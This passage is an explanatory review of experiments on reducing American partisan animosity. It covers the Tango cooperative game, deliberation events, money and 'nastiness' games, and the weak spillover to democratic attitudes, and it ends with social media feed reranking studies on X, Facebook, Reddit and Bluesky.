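Woodley and colleagues found that players were warmer toward the other party, divided money more equally and believed political opponents saw them more favorably. These effects persisted for up to four months. Greene told the Harvard Gazette that they last "at least a month and often up to four months", so one month is a safer estimate than four for a typical session.

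The money test somewhat supports the thermometer ratings. In one preregistered experiment, 626 people decided how to divide $100 between supporters of the two parties. Those who had played with an opponent gave the other side more. The researchers carried out only one randomly chosen participant's decision, so each person knew that theirs could count but probably wouldn't. The money also came out of their party's share rather than their own pocket, which made it easier to be generous than in the megastudy, where people gave away part of their own 50 cents.

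Five experiments found similar results, so the finding is unlikely to be luck. But the researchers who ran them also invented the game, Tango, and now offer it to universities and companies, so a replication by a team with no stake in it would be valuable. The players were recruited online, and some were very experienced research participants. In a comment on Greene's slides, one player called the game possibly the coolest of the 11,000 experiments they had taken part in. Someone like that may enjoy chatting with an anonymous stranger more than most Americans would.

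A field test at Cornell University's Dyson School avoided some of this self-selection because the school asked all first-year students to play. The incoming class was split about equally between liberals and conservatives, and the game paired students at random for twenty minutes. Of the students who played, 188 completed all the measures. Their agreement that both liberals and conservatives make valid points rose by 4.9 points out of 100 overall, and by 7.4 among those whose partner had different views. After the anonymous game, 73% of students in mixed pairs chose to share contact details, compared with 60% in like-minded pairs. These are immediate results, so they don't show whether the change lasted through the first semester.

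Tango is harder to distribute than a video because two people have to be online at the same time. Universities can arrange this more easily than most institutions, and WBUR (2026) shows students playing it at Harvard's 2025 first-year orientation. The team has also run a trial at a Fortune 500 company and begun pilot tests in Israel.

### Workshops and deliberative weekends

Longer in-person meetings give people more time to get to know each other but require more commitment. In 2019 the political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Dominik Stecula brought together more than 500 Democrats and Republicans who were willing to meet in libraries, schools and community centers around Philadelphia. In The Fulcrum, they describe cross-party conversation as a way to reduce animosity but note that most people don't want to talk to the other side because they expect it to be a waste of time.

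Braver Angels, a nonprofit, runs workshops in which small groups of "Reds" and "Blues" examine their stereotypes of each other and what each side admires or regrets in its own politics. Baron and colleagues tested the workshops in a randomized experiment with university students, *Can Americans Depolarize?* (2021). The workshops reduced polarization in the views students stated and on an implicit test designed to pick up less deliberate reactions. Some of the effects faded over time.

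In September 2019, America in One Room brought together more than 500 registered voters from across the United States for a long weekend to discuss five major policy issues in moderated small groups. Fishkin and colleagues reported in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) that affective polarization fell a great deal among participants compared with a control group. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) reported that about a year after the event, participants still differed from the control group in how they voted, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement. That is a long time for an effect to last, but people can become more engaged in politics without staying warmer toward opponents.

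The organizers of America in One Room invited a random sample of voters, which is better than advertising for people who like discussing politics. But invitees could still decline, and people who look after small children or despise the other party are less likely to give up a weekend. The Tango team says dialogue programs in general have this problem, attracting people who are already open to civil discussion and missing the most entrenched.

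Volunteers may nevertheless become more willing to meet opponents again. In *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, one discussion raised willingness to talk politics with the other side by 1.19 points on an 11-point scale, and comfort with having friends on that side by 0.5 points. If people act on this, one conversation could lead to others and make the effect last. This is hard to test when the control group is waiting for its own discussion, because soon there is no untreated group left for comparison. The study's author therefore urges caution about comparisons made two to three weeks later.

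### What could make an effect last

No experiment has tested all the possible reasons side by side, but comparing the existing ones rules out some simple answers.

| Treatment | Time spent | Live partner from the other party | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four strongest megastudy treatments | Up to 8 minutes | No | 2.7 to 4.5 points left after two weeks |
| Three treatments in a week | Three brief sessions | No | Some reduction left after a month |
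| Perfect-day conversation | About 12 minutes | Yes | No measurable effect after three months |
| Tango | About an hour | Yes | Some effects left for up to four months |

Effects can fade even when people talk with a real partner. The perfect-day conversations that Santoro and Broockman arranged by video raised warmth by 9 degrees, as much as Tango did by text, but the gain was gone three months later. Effects can also last for weeks without a real partner. Hall and colleagues found one after a month, and a five-minute conversation with a chatbot left Democrats slightly warmer toward Republicans a week later (d = 0.15), according to *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026).

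Tango's developers favor cooperation as the explanation. Talking about a perfect day is pleasant, but neither person needs the other for anything. In Tango, a Democrat stuck on a question about hunting may win the point because her Republican partner knows the answer, which gives her a reason to value his knowledge. Greene also suggests that the game works when players enjoy it, feel successful, sense mutual respect and see their partner as typical of the other party. The last condition is important for contact theory in general, because a Democrat who decides that her partner is "not like other Republicans" can value him as a teammate without changing her view of Republicans.

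The Cornell results suggest that being paired with a political opponent accounts for only part of the benefit. Students with a dissimilar partner changed more in their views on whether both sides make valid points, but interest in getting to know people with opposing views rose by 3.3 points whoever the partner was. The questions or the fun of the game may have caused that increase. Researchers could isolate the effect of cooperation by comparing pairs of political opponents who play together with pairs who answer the same questions but play against each other.

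Tango sessions are also much longer than most treatments. The megastudy included a joint trivia quiz for members of both parties, but its rules limited every treatment to eight minutes, according to Harvard Kennedy School. The quiz lowered animosity by between 3.4 and 5.1 points, around half of what an hour of Tango achieves. The megastudy retested only ten treatments, and the quiz was not among the strongest, so there is little evidence on whether the shorter version's effect fades faster. Time spent in treatment can't fully explain how long effects last, because Hall and colleagues needed only three brief sessions to get an effect that lasted a month.

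Effects may also need a lasting change in what people see and whom they meet. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) altered people's social media feeds for months and narrowed the gap between in-party and out-party warmth by about 1.5 degrees. This is a small effect, and the researchers measured it while the feeds were still altered, so it shows what continued exposure can maintain. Tango's effect lasted even though most players presumably went back to the same friends and news after their hour, which suggests that some effects can survive in unchanged surroundings. Some players could have changed their surroundings, though, by swapping contact details and making a new friend. In the Cornell test, both people in 46% of mixed pairs agreed to be put in touch.

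The least favorable explanation for the lasting effects is that the studies included only people willing to take part. Random assignment makes the comparison among participants fair, but the result may not apply to people who would never join. Still, Santoro and Broockman also studied people who had agreed to talk to a stranger, and the effect they found disappeared, so willing participants don't guarantee a lasting effect.

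Dropout is a more serious problem, because it can make a treatment seem to work after its effect has gone. Suppose the effect has worn off completely, and half of the people in each group rate the other party at 20 and half at 40, for an average of 30. Everyone in the control group answers the final survey, but half of the people at 20 in the treatment group don't. The treatment group's average rises to 33.3, and the treatment seems to have warmed people by 3.3 degrees. Even enthusiastic participants can drop out quickly. When Greene hosted a game for Harvard alumni, only 52 of the 78 players completed the final survey. To interpret effects measured after four months, readers therefore need to know how many people from each group came back and how hostile the missing ones were at the start.

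If the four-month results hold up in such a check, they would be hard to reconcile with Keskintürk's view that experiments "simply cannot change dispositions". A likable teammate might come to mind during a survey that evening, but would be less likely to midway through the following season. The results would also fit the advice of Holliday and colleagues, who are pessimistic about short treatments but consider real dialogue the most effective tool available and want schools to teach it.

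## Do warmer feelings change behavior or support for democracy?

Treatments that make Americans warmer toward the other party also make them a little more generous and less spiteful toward its supporters when small sums of money are at stake. The same treatments have had much less effect on support for democratic rules, and almost no effect on opposition to political violence. Researchers use the term "spillover" for a change in behavior or other attitudes that follows from warmer feelings. The evidence for it is stronger in some European countries than in the United States.

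### Dividing money with an opponent

In the megastudy's division task, Voelkel and colleagues found that the 25 treatments raised the average gift to an opponent by 2.2 cents, from 17.6 of the 50 cents. The average treatment therefore closed about 30% of the gap to an even split of 25 cents. The increase was 4.4% of the 50 cents, close to the average effect on the thermometer.

Sharing money with a stranger is real behavior, but it required little of participants. They made the choice in the same survey as the thermometer rating, they never met the stranger, and no one lost more than 50 cents. Dividing the money may be little more than another way to state a feeling, which would explain why gifts and warmth rose together closely across the treatments. The same doubt applies to the $100 that Tango players divided between the parties.

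Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*, measured willingness to harm opponents with a second game, in which participants could give up some of their own money to reduce an opponent's earnings. Correcting participants' mistaken beliefs about the other party's policy views made them warmer toward its supporters, but they were just as willing to pay to reduce those supporters' earnings.

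### The nastiness game

Someone who gives an opponent nothing may simply want the money. Fetchenhauer and colleagues, in *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA*, first faced this problem in a trust game, a standard two-player experiment. Person A can keep $2.50 or send it to Person B. If A sends it, B can either take $3.75 and give A the same, or take $11 and leave A with nothing. Among 346 Democratic and Republican voters, 53.5% took the $11 when A was a political opponent, compared with 33.5% when A was from their own party. Political hostility made a difference, but the larger payout was also tempting regardless of A's party.

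The team therefore designed a "nastiness game" that removes the temptation. If A sends the money, B receives $2.50 no matter what, and only decides whether A gets $3.75 or nothing. Even so, 34.0% of the 494 players left an opponent with nothing, and 8.1% did this to someone from their own party. Players treated members of their own party about as well as strangers whose politics they didn't know, so the difference came from treating opponents worse.

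Many of the players who left an opponent with nothing thought it was the right thing to do. When asked how they ought to decide, 46% of them chose the most extreme answer, that they should send the opponent nothing. Players were also too pessimistic about each other, expecting 36% of opponents to pass on the money when 66% did.

In a third experiment, Fetchenhauer and colleagues showed about half of roughly 1,000 players the positive contact video, the beer commercial that had reduced animosity more than any other treatment in the megastudy. It runs less than five minutes. The share who left an opponent with nothing fell from 28.5% to 21.9%, a drop of almost a quarter. But the share who trusted an opponent with their money rose only from 54.9% to 58.6%, which could easily be chance.

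Trust may be harder to change because it depends on expectations as well as feelings. A Democrat might like Republicans a little more after the film and still expect a Republican to leave her with nothing. If so, telling players how many opponents pass on the money could increase trust more than a heartwarming film would.

There are reasons to be cautious about the fall in nastiness. The video affected feelings much less than it had in the earlier megastudy, raising players' liking for opponents by d = 0.14, compared with a d = 0.53 reduction in animosity in the megastudy. It also made no significant difference on Fetchenhauer and colleagues' stricter measure, which counted only players who were nasty to an opponent and kind to someone from their own party. The video might have made some viewers kinder to everyone, or the fall in nastiness may have been partly due to chance.

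### Soccer teams in Iraq and classrooms in Nigeria

Field experiments in places with violent religious conflict test behavior with higher stakes than a few dollars. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) set up soccer leagues for Christian amateurs whom ISIS had driven from their homes. Mousa added three players to each team for a two-month season, choosing at random which teams got Muslims and which got fellow Christians.

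Christians who had played with Muslims were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize, and 13 points more likely to say they would accept a place on a mixed team the next season. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims at least once a week. Some of that last difference comes from teams that stayed together, although 15% of the mixed teams had also recruited Muslims from other teams or from the neighborhood.

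Mousa found no such change toward Muslims outside the league. Each player received an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city 40 minutes away by car. Players from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to use it, or to attend a dinner with Muslim players and their families. Most attitudes also stayed the same. Players from mixed teams blamed Muslims for Christian suffering as much as other players did and felt no more comfortable with Muslim neighbors. They did agree more that dividing Iraq by religion and ethnicity is arbitrary.

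Scacco and Warren (2018), in *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, ran a similar test in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of deadly riots between Christians and Muslims. They drew a random sample of 849 young men from poor neighborhoods and offered some of them sixteen weeks of computer classes. Some classes mixed Christians and Muslims, while others had students of only one religion. The classes contained no message about peace, so students had little reason to give answers they thought the researchers wanted.

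After the course, students from mixed classes were as prejudiced as before, but in games with money they discriminated less against the other religion than students from single-religion classes did. Scacco and Warren also compared both groups with men who had taken no course. Mixed-class students treated people of the other religion only slightly better than these men did, while students from single-religion classes treated them significantly worse. Most of the difference between the classes therefore came from young men spending four months exclusively among their own group. Without the third group, the study would have overstated how much contact reduced discrimination.

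In both countries, then, people's behavior differed while most of their attitudes did not. A possible reason is that a survey question about "Muslims" or "Christians" brings to mind years of violence, whereas a decision about Saturday's training session concerns a few familiar people. These results come from religious groups after a war and may not carry over to American parties. Still, they are a reason not to judge a program by thermometer ratings alone, since it can fail to warm people toward a group and still get them to play soccer with some of its members.

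### Why correlation is not enough

There are good reasons to expect animosity to weaken support for democracy. A Democrat who considers Republicans dangerous may see closing polling places in Republican areas as self-defense. Most people endorse equal rights in general but may be tempted to make an exception for people they hate. Either way, someone who comes to dislike the other party less should become more willing to let it compete and win.

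Surveys sometimes find that people with more animosity also hold more antidemocratic attitudes, but this doesn't establish that one causes the other. A man who listens every day to a radio host who calls the other party evil and its victories fraudulent will probably dislike that party and also want his own to reject election results. If a friend from the other party softened his feelings, he might still believe the host's claim that the elections were stolen. Antidemocratic attitudes could also cause animosity. A woman who has decided that her party must hold on to power by any means may come to hate the people who try to vote it out.

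In the United States, even the correlation between partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes is weak and only sometimes present, according to *Putting the affect into affective polarisation*, a review of the research. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* (Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues, 2024) divided Americans into three groups by how polarized their feelings were. The most polarized third was the most supportive of censoring opponents and of putting party above the Constitution in a disputed election. The least polarized third was the most supportive of political violence and of reducing the number of polling places for the other party. All these differences were small.

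### Experiments that changed feelings and little else

Experiments avoid the problem, because a randomly assigned treatment can't be caused by a person's media habits or earlier views. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, ran five experiments with 12,341 participants. In four, people played three rounds of a trust game and were led to think that a supporter of the other party either trusted them with a large sum or sent them nothing. The friendly version changed feelings by about as much as three decades of rising polarization had.

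After the friendly games, people were less bothered by the idea of dealing with opponents, but Broockman and colleagues found no change in anything else they measured. Participants were as willing as before to break democratic norms for their party's benefit. They gave similar estimates of unemployment and of deaths from COVID-19 under President Trump. Some participants learned how their own member of Congress had voted on three issues. Those who had just had a good experience with an opponent were no more likely to hold unwelcome votes against a representative from their own party, and no more appreciative of one who worked with the other side.

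Broockman and colleagues argue that feelings toward the parties matter most when people have nothing else to base a judgment on. A question such as "Would you mind having a Republican neighbor?" gives no details about the neighbor, so a Democrat answers it with her general feeling about Republicans. When she judges her representative, she can consider the economy, the representative's votes and which party she has always supported. On this view, earlier research overestimated the harm animosity does because it relied on vague questions.

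Voelkel and colleagues (2022) tested three ways to reduce partisan animosity in experiments with 8,385 participants. Some participants wrote about someone they liked in the other party, and some had their beliefs about that party's policy views corrected. Others watched a video about the friendship between the Democrat Joe Biden and the Republican John McCain, while their control group watched one about the history of neckties. Animosity fell by about 2 to 4 points, but support for undemocratic candidates, for redrawing districts to weaken the other party's votes, and for partisan violence did not fall.

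Reductions of 2 to 4 points in animosity are a weak test, though. Suppose every 5-point fall in animosity lowered support for undemocratic practices by 1 point. A treatment that reduced animosity by 3 points would lower that support by only 0.6 points. With 2,000 people in each group, and answers that varied as much as they did in the megastudy, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points, so the researchers would probably miss the effect. The trust games are more informative because they changed feelings much more. The perfect-day conversations that Santoro and Broockman arranged are also more informative. They raised warmth by 9 degrees but did not change attitudes toward democratic accountability.

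### What else moved in the megastudy

The megastudy measured the effects of 25 treatments on eight outcomes, which allows a different kind of test. If lower animosity leads to, say, less support for violence, the treatments that reduce animosity most should generally also reduce support for violence most. Voelkel and colleagues calculated the correlation between the treatments' effects on animosity and their effects on each outcome. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of effects rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

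| Outcome | Correlation with effects on animosity | Treatments that significantly improved it, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of people in general | 0.73 | 11 |
| Discomfort with personal contact with opponents | 0.71 | 12 |
| Opposition to cooperation between the parties | 0.60 | 6 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 0.56 | 6 |
| Rejection of facts that favor the other party | 0.45 | 5 |
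| Support for undemocratic practices | 0.25 | 6 |
| Support for partisan violence | −0.02 | 5 |

The top rows fit what Broockman and colleagues found, since warmth is most closely tied to how people feel about dealing with others. The results in the bottom rows surprised people in the field. Before seeing the results, 98 academics and 51 practitioners who work on polarization predicted each treatment's effects, and their predictions implied correlations of about 0.5 between effects on animosity and effects on both undemocratic practices and violence.

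The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 25 treatments. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the experts' prediction for undemocratic practices may have been close. For violence, the range is about −0.4 to 0.4, which excludes their prediction.

Some treatments reduced animosity but made antidemocratic attitudes worse. Support for undemocratic practices rose among people who read about the "exhausted majority", described a likable opponent, or learned that opponents would not accept national disasters to win an election. Voelkel and colleagues found that different political groups accounted for the increase in each case, such as conservative Republicans for one treatment and conservative Democrats for another, so there is probably no single explanation. The exhausted-majority text had the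 second-largest effect on animosity of all 25 treatments, so it would have looked like a success if judged by the feeling thermometer alone.

The main evidence that warmer feelings do affect support for democracy comes from results on support for undemocratic candidates. The correlation was 0.56, and the four treatments that reduced animosity most, by 9 points or more, all significantly reduced this support. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments missed the link because their treatments were too weak. The link matters for democracy because politicians have a reason to follow the rules when voters refuse to elect those who break them.

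Animosity affects votes for such candidates but hardly affects views of what they do, even though the questions were similar. One asked Republicans whether their party should refuse to accept elections it loses, and another asked how they would vote if a Republican candidate had said it should. The difference is that deserting a candidate helps the other party. A Republican who hates Democrats may think her candidate is wrong about elections and vote for him anyway, because she can't bear to see the Democrat win. If she comes to dislike Democrats less, a Democratic win becomes easier to accept, even though her opinion of the candidate's statement hasn't changed.

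The exhausted-majority text fits this interpretation particularly well. It made people more accepting of undemocratic practices but less willing to vote for undemocratic candidates. This combination makes more sense if warmer feelings make it easier to vote against one's own side than if they strengthen people's democratic principles.

Even support for undemocratic candidates fell more with other approaches than with reducing animosity. It fell most after the quiz that corrected beliefs about opponents' support for undemocratic actions and a video about democratic collapse in countries such as Venezuela and Turkey. These two treatments also most reduced support for undemocratic practices, by 5.8 and 4.7 points. The quiz probably works because people who expect the other party to cheat feel entitled to cheat first. A Republican who learns that most Democrats would accept losing an election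 has less reason to want his own party to reject a loss.

The collapse video also raised support for partisan violence by 2.3 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans. It ended with footage of the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which many Republicans regard as a legitimate protest. The largest reduction, 2.8 points, came from a film in which people discover that the other side dehumanizes them less than they thought. That was about a quarter of average support, which was only 10.8 to begin with.

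In an interview with Grossmann (2023), Robb Willer, one of the megastudy's leaders, gives two reasons why antidemocratic attitudes were harder to change. Researchers and activists have worked on animosity for much longer, so they have better ideas for reducing it. The questions about democracy were also demanding, because they asked people to put a rule above their own party's interests. Willer admits he isn't sure he would abandon his own party's candidate over one or two violations.

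The improvements in antidemocratic attitudes also mostly faded. After two weeks, Voelkel and colleagues could detect only one of the ten effects on undemocratic practices and violence that they retested. The treatments kept 7% of their original effect on support for undemocratic practices, compared with 32% for animosity. They kept 42% of their effect on support for undemocratic candidates, and two of them still had a significant effect on it.

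### Nine countries

Nearly all of this research is American, and the United States may be unusual. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment with about 18,000 people in the United States, Brazil and seven European countries. Participants named the parties whose supporters they liked most and least. The researchers then told some of them that the two groups have quite a lot in common and asked them to list at least three similarities.

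Across all nine countries, this short task raised warmth toward the least-liked group by almost 4 points. People who did it were less inclined to avoid opponents and less approving of discrimination against them. They also expressed more support for universal suffrage and for the other party's right to take part in elections. In the American experiments, by contrast, warmer feelings had not changed support for democratic norms.

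In the same data, people who felt colder toward their opponents were also more accepting of aggression, less satisfied with democracy and somewhat more likely to intend to vote. But when the writing task made people warmer, none of these three changed in the combined sample. Something other than animosity probably explains much of those correlations.

The results varied between countries. Warmth rose by about 10 points in the United Kingdom and 7 in Poland, but hardly at all in France, Spain and Brazil. In the United Kingdom, Poland, Germany and Sweden, the task improved at least one attitude toward opponents as people and at least one toward the political system. In Italy, people became warmer toward their opponents but also more accepting of aggression, more opposed to compromise, less supportive of democratic norms and less satisfied with democracy. The researchers wonder whether the task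 reminded Italians how tired they were of politics, but they have no direct evidence.

In the United States, the task had little or no effect on any of these outcomes. The researchers suggest that Americans have argued about polarization and democracy for so long that a few minutes of writing no longer changes their minds. A simpler explanation may be that American participants warmed by only about 3 points, an increase that was not quite statistically significant, so there was little change in feeling that could have spilled over. Alone, the American results are weak evidence against spillover. They are more convincing when considered with the trust games, which changed Americans' feelings far more but did not change their democratic attitudes.

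Berntzen, one of the researchers, told the University of Bergen that polarization weakens support for democratic norms and that "too much polarization is dangerous". The combined results point that way, but two features of the experiment call for more caution. One is that it made 63 comparisons, covering seven outcomes in each of nine countries, and about three would look significant by chance alone. That is a reason not to build theories on a single surprising result, including Italy's.

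Alternatively, writing about similarities may affect democratic attitudes directly. In Brazil, support for undemocratic norms fell slightly even though warmth toward opponents had not risen. A Brazilian who writes that supporters of both camps love their children and worry about crime may conclude that both deserve a vote, without liking the other camp any better. If the same thing happened in Poland or Germany, the writing task improved democratic attitudes there directly rather than by making feelings warmer. Researchers could help settle this by testing, in the same countries, a second treatment that raises warmth without mentioning similarities, such as the trust game.

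### Could the effect be slow?

Most of these experiments measured attitudes within minutes of a treatment, while animosity builds up over years. A woman who despises the other party may stop visiting the cousin who votes for it and switch to news that confirms her opinion. After ten years, she may be convinced that its supporters would rig any election they could. Her animosity would then have damaged her support for democracy, and a short film that warms her feelings for an afternoon would not reverse the damage. An experiment that finds no change in support for democracy after such a film therefore does not show that animosity is harmless.

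Peter Coleman, a social psychologist at Columbia University, makes a similar objection in Scientific American's *Making Friends with Political Opponents Doesn't Improve Support for Democracy*. "Eight-minute interventions aren't going to move the needle," he says of people deeply committed to partisan violence. He puts more hope in years of ordinary mixing at bake sales and Little League games. His example is Watertown, a city in upstate New York with a reputation for political tolerance, where about a quarter of couples include supporters of both parties. But tolerant people may be more willing to marry across party lines, so Watertown doesn't establish that mixing makes people more tolerant.

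Broockman and colleagues accept that their experiments leave open whether effects accumulate. The experiments also succeeded mainly in making people warmer, and damage may be easier to do than to repair. Rising hostility could persuade people that the other party must never win, and they might still believe it after the hostility eased. Experiments on individuals can also miss effects on politicians. A governor can ignore a court ruling without fear of losing voters if millions of them would never consider the other party, and warming a few thousand survey participants doesn't change that.

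If years of animosity slowly wear down support for democracy, however, the Americans with the most animosity should by now be clearly the most antidemocratic, and *Uncommon and nonpartisan* did not find that. Something else could be hiding the pattern. For example, people who follow politics closely might dislike the other party more but also care more about democratic rules, which could mask the effect of animosity. But a large effect would be difficult to hide completely, so the survey evidence makes a small effect more likely than a large one.

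The direct test is to keep animosity low for a long time and then measure support for democracy. This is expensive because most treatments fade within days or weeks, so researchers would have to keep renewing them. *Third Time's the Charm?*, a paper for an April 2026 conference, comes closer to this test with three treatments that each run for several weeks. If support for democratic norms improved, the one-off experiments would have been too short to find the effect. If it didn't, the case for a slow effect would weaken, though Americans' feelings have cooled over a much longer period than a few weeks.

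## Does changing a social media feed reduce animosity?

Several experiments have reduced affective polarization by changing which posts people see, but the best-documented effects are only about one to two points on the feeling thermometer. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no effect, though at least one of them could have missed an effect this small.

People return to a feed every day, unlike a video or a quiz. The effect of a single video mostly fades within weeks. A feed's ranking algorithm, the software that selects and orders the posts, runs each time someone opens the app, so a change to the algorithm continues to affect users for as long as it stays in place. A Democrat might, for example, see ten fewer furious posts about Republicans every day. If each day's effect fades within days or weeks, the total effect should rise at first and then level off.

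### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers used to need a platform's cooperation to experiment on its algorithm. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) worked without it in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, using a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a draft of the study, describes the method. When a participant opened X, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server, which picked out the political ones. A large language model then checked each political post for eight kinds of content, such as dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post that expressed at least four of them counted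 as hostile. The eight kinds match the eight outcomes in the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues.

The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, it ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts to the treatment group's feeds. These posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the recipient's own politics.

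The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. Each estimate is imprecise, with plausible values from almost zero to more than 4 degrees. But the two changes to the feed moved feelings in opposite directions, which would be unlikely if neither had any effect. The effects did not detectably differ between Democrats and Republicans.

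At the start, roughly 17 of the 158 posts people saw each day were hostile. The first treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% compared with the control group, while the second raised it by only 23%. Adding a few hostile posts a day may therefore cool people's feelings about as much as removing nearly all of them warms those feelings, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

Demand effects are less of a concern here than with a film about opponents who become friends. About 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. (This also means that a platform could make such a change without most users knowing.)

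Piccardi and colleagues also placed short surveys inside the feeds. On a scale from 0 to 100, anger was about 5 points lower and sadness about 4 points lower among people who saw fewer hostile posts, and both rose by similar amounts among people who saw more. People who saw fewer hostile posts were 3.2 degrees warmer toward the other party in these surveys, compared with 2.1 degrees in the survey the day after the experiment. The difference could be an early sign of fading or chance. There was no later survey, so we don't know how long the effect lasted once people had their normal feeds back.

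### Five algorithms on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* used a similar extension to test changes over a longer period and on more platforms. It compared five algorithms with the platforms' own rankings in the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people between September 2024 and February 2025. Three of the algorithms came from a competition among researchers, and the research team chose the other two.

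The main outcome was an index that combines thermometer ratings with how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The table shows each algorithm's effect, in standard deviations, on this index and on users' reported experience on the platforms. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Algorithm | Change to the feed | Polarization | User experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable and politically varied news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* |
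| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up, and insults and outrage down | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
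| All five combined | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

All five estimates show a reduction in polarization, which suggests that quite different changes to a feed can help. The differences between the algorithms are too small to tell which works best. The combined effect is very small, about a seventh of the size usually considered a small effect.

Part of even this effect came from participants feeling slightly colder toward their own party (by 0.028 standard deviations). They also felt slightly warmer toward the other party (by 0.025), though neither change was statistically significant on its own. The gap between the two thermometer ratings narrowed by 1.5 degrees, which also fell just short of statistical significance. If the two changes contributed equally, warmth toward the other party rose by less than one degree. The team compares its 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found,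 but the 2.1 measures only warmth toward the other party, so the difference between the studies is larger than it looks.

It is unclear whether the effect grew, held steady or faded, because the team combined its two surveys into one estimate. It ran the first in the week before the November election and the second shortly before the January inauguration. By the January survey, the two "bridging" algorithms had been running for a little over four months and the other three for about three. The team suspects that the effect had stabilized by then, because users tend to adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. The team also asked weekly questions inside the feeds, which could have tracked the effect over time, but it detected no effect in the answers, possibly because few people responded.

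The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding" in its post about the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. A platform could leave a new algorithm in place forever, but the experiment doesn't show that the effect would build up or survive a return to the old feed. Comparing studies doesn't suggest a buildup either, since a week of reranking on X had at least as large an effect as months of the prosocial algorithms.

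The effect may have been smaller because participants spent less time on the altered feeds. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, where participants spent an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms. Participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, who were told to use X on the web every day, averaged 44 minutes. The prosocial ranking team therefore expects a larger effect if a platform changed its feeds on phones as well. It also argues that less hostile users would share less hostile posts, and that journalists and politicians would adapt what they write to the new algorithm. These predictions are reasonable, but testing them would require changing the feeds of whole networks of people.

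As in most experiments that warm feelings, support for partisan violence did not change. Neither did empathy for the other party, well-being or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The slightly worse user experience came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, perhaps because news can be depressing and posts that contradict people's expectations can be unpleasant. Across the five algorithms, people spent about 20 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 20 more on X, so a less polarizing feed does not necessarily shrink a platform's audience.

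### Less of the loudest accounts

A small number of users post a large share of the toxic content, so another approach is to limit their reach. William Brady and colleagues tried this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first favored posts likely to attract reactions, as the algorithms of large platforms do. The second showed the newest posts first. The third, a "diversified extremity" feed, reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post constantly.

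In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady stresses that the third feed evened out how much each user was heard and made no "top-down decision about content itself". Northwestern, however, says the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

The engagement-based feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

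People with the engagement-based feed also overestimated how much others in their network disliked the other party. This misperception could increase their own animosity, since a Democrat who thinks all her friends despise Republicans may feel some pressure to despise them too. But people can misjudge their friends without becoming more hostile themselves, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that a diversified feed would reduce animosity. Bluesky's users also lean left, and Republicans there may not be typical of their party.

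Users can remove extreme accounts themselves. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants, in which researchers gave people an incentive to unfollow hyperpartisan influencers on X. Their feelings toward the out-party improved by 23.5% compared with the control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. They also engaged with more accurate news and were more satisfied with their feeds.

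If the control group rated the other party at 20 degrees, a 23.5% improvement would be 4.7 degrees. If it rated the other party at 30, the improvement would be about 7 degrees. Either would be at least twice the effect of reranking hostile posts on X.

Unfollowing an account changes the feed until the user follows it again. Participants who never followed the accounts again were still receiving the treatment six months later, so the result doesn't show that warmer feelings last after hostile posts return. Participants also knew exactly what had changed and could guess why, which makes a demand effect harder to rule out than in the reranking experiment.

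### Experiments that found no effect

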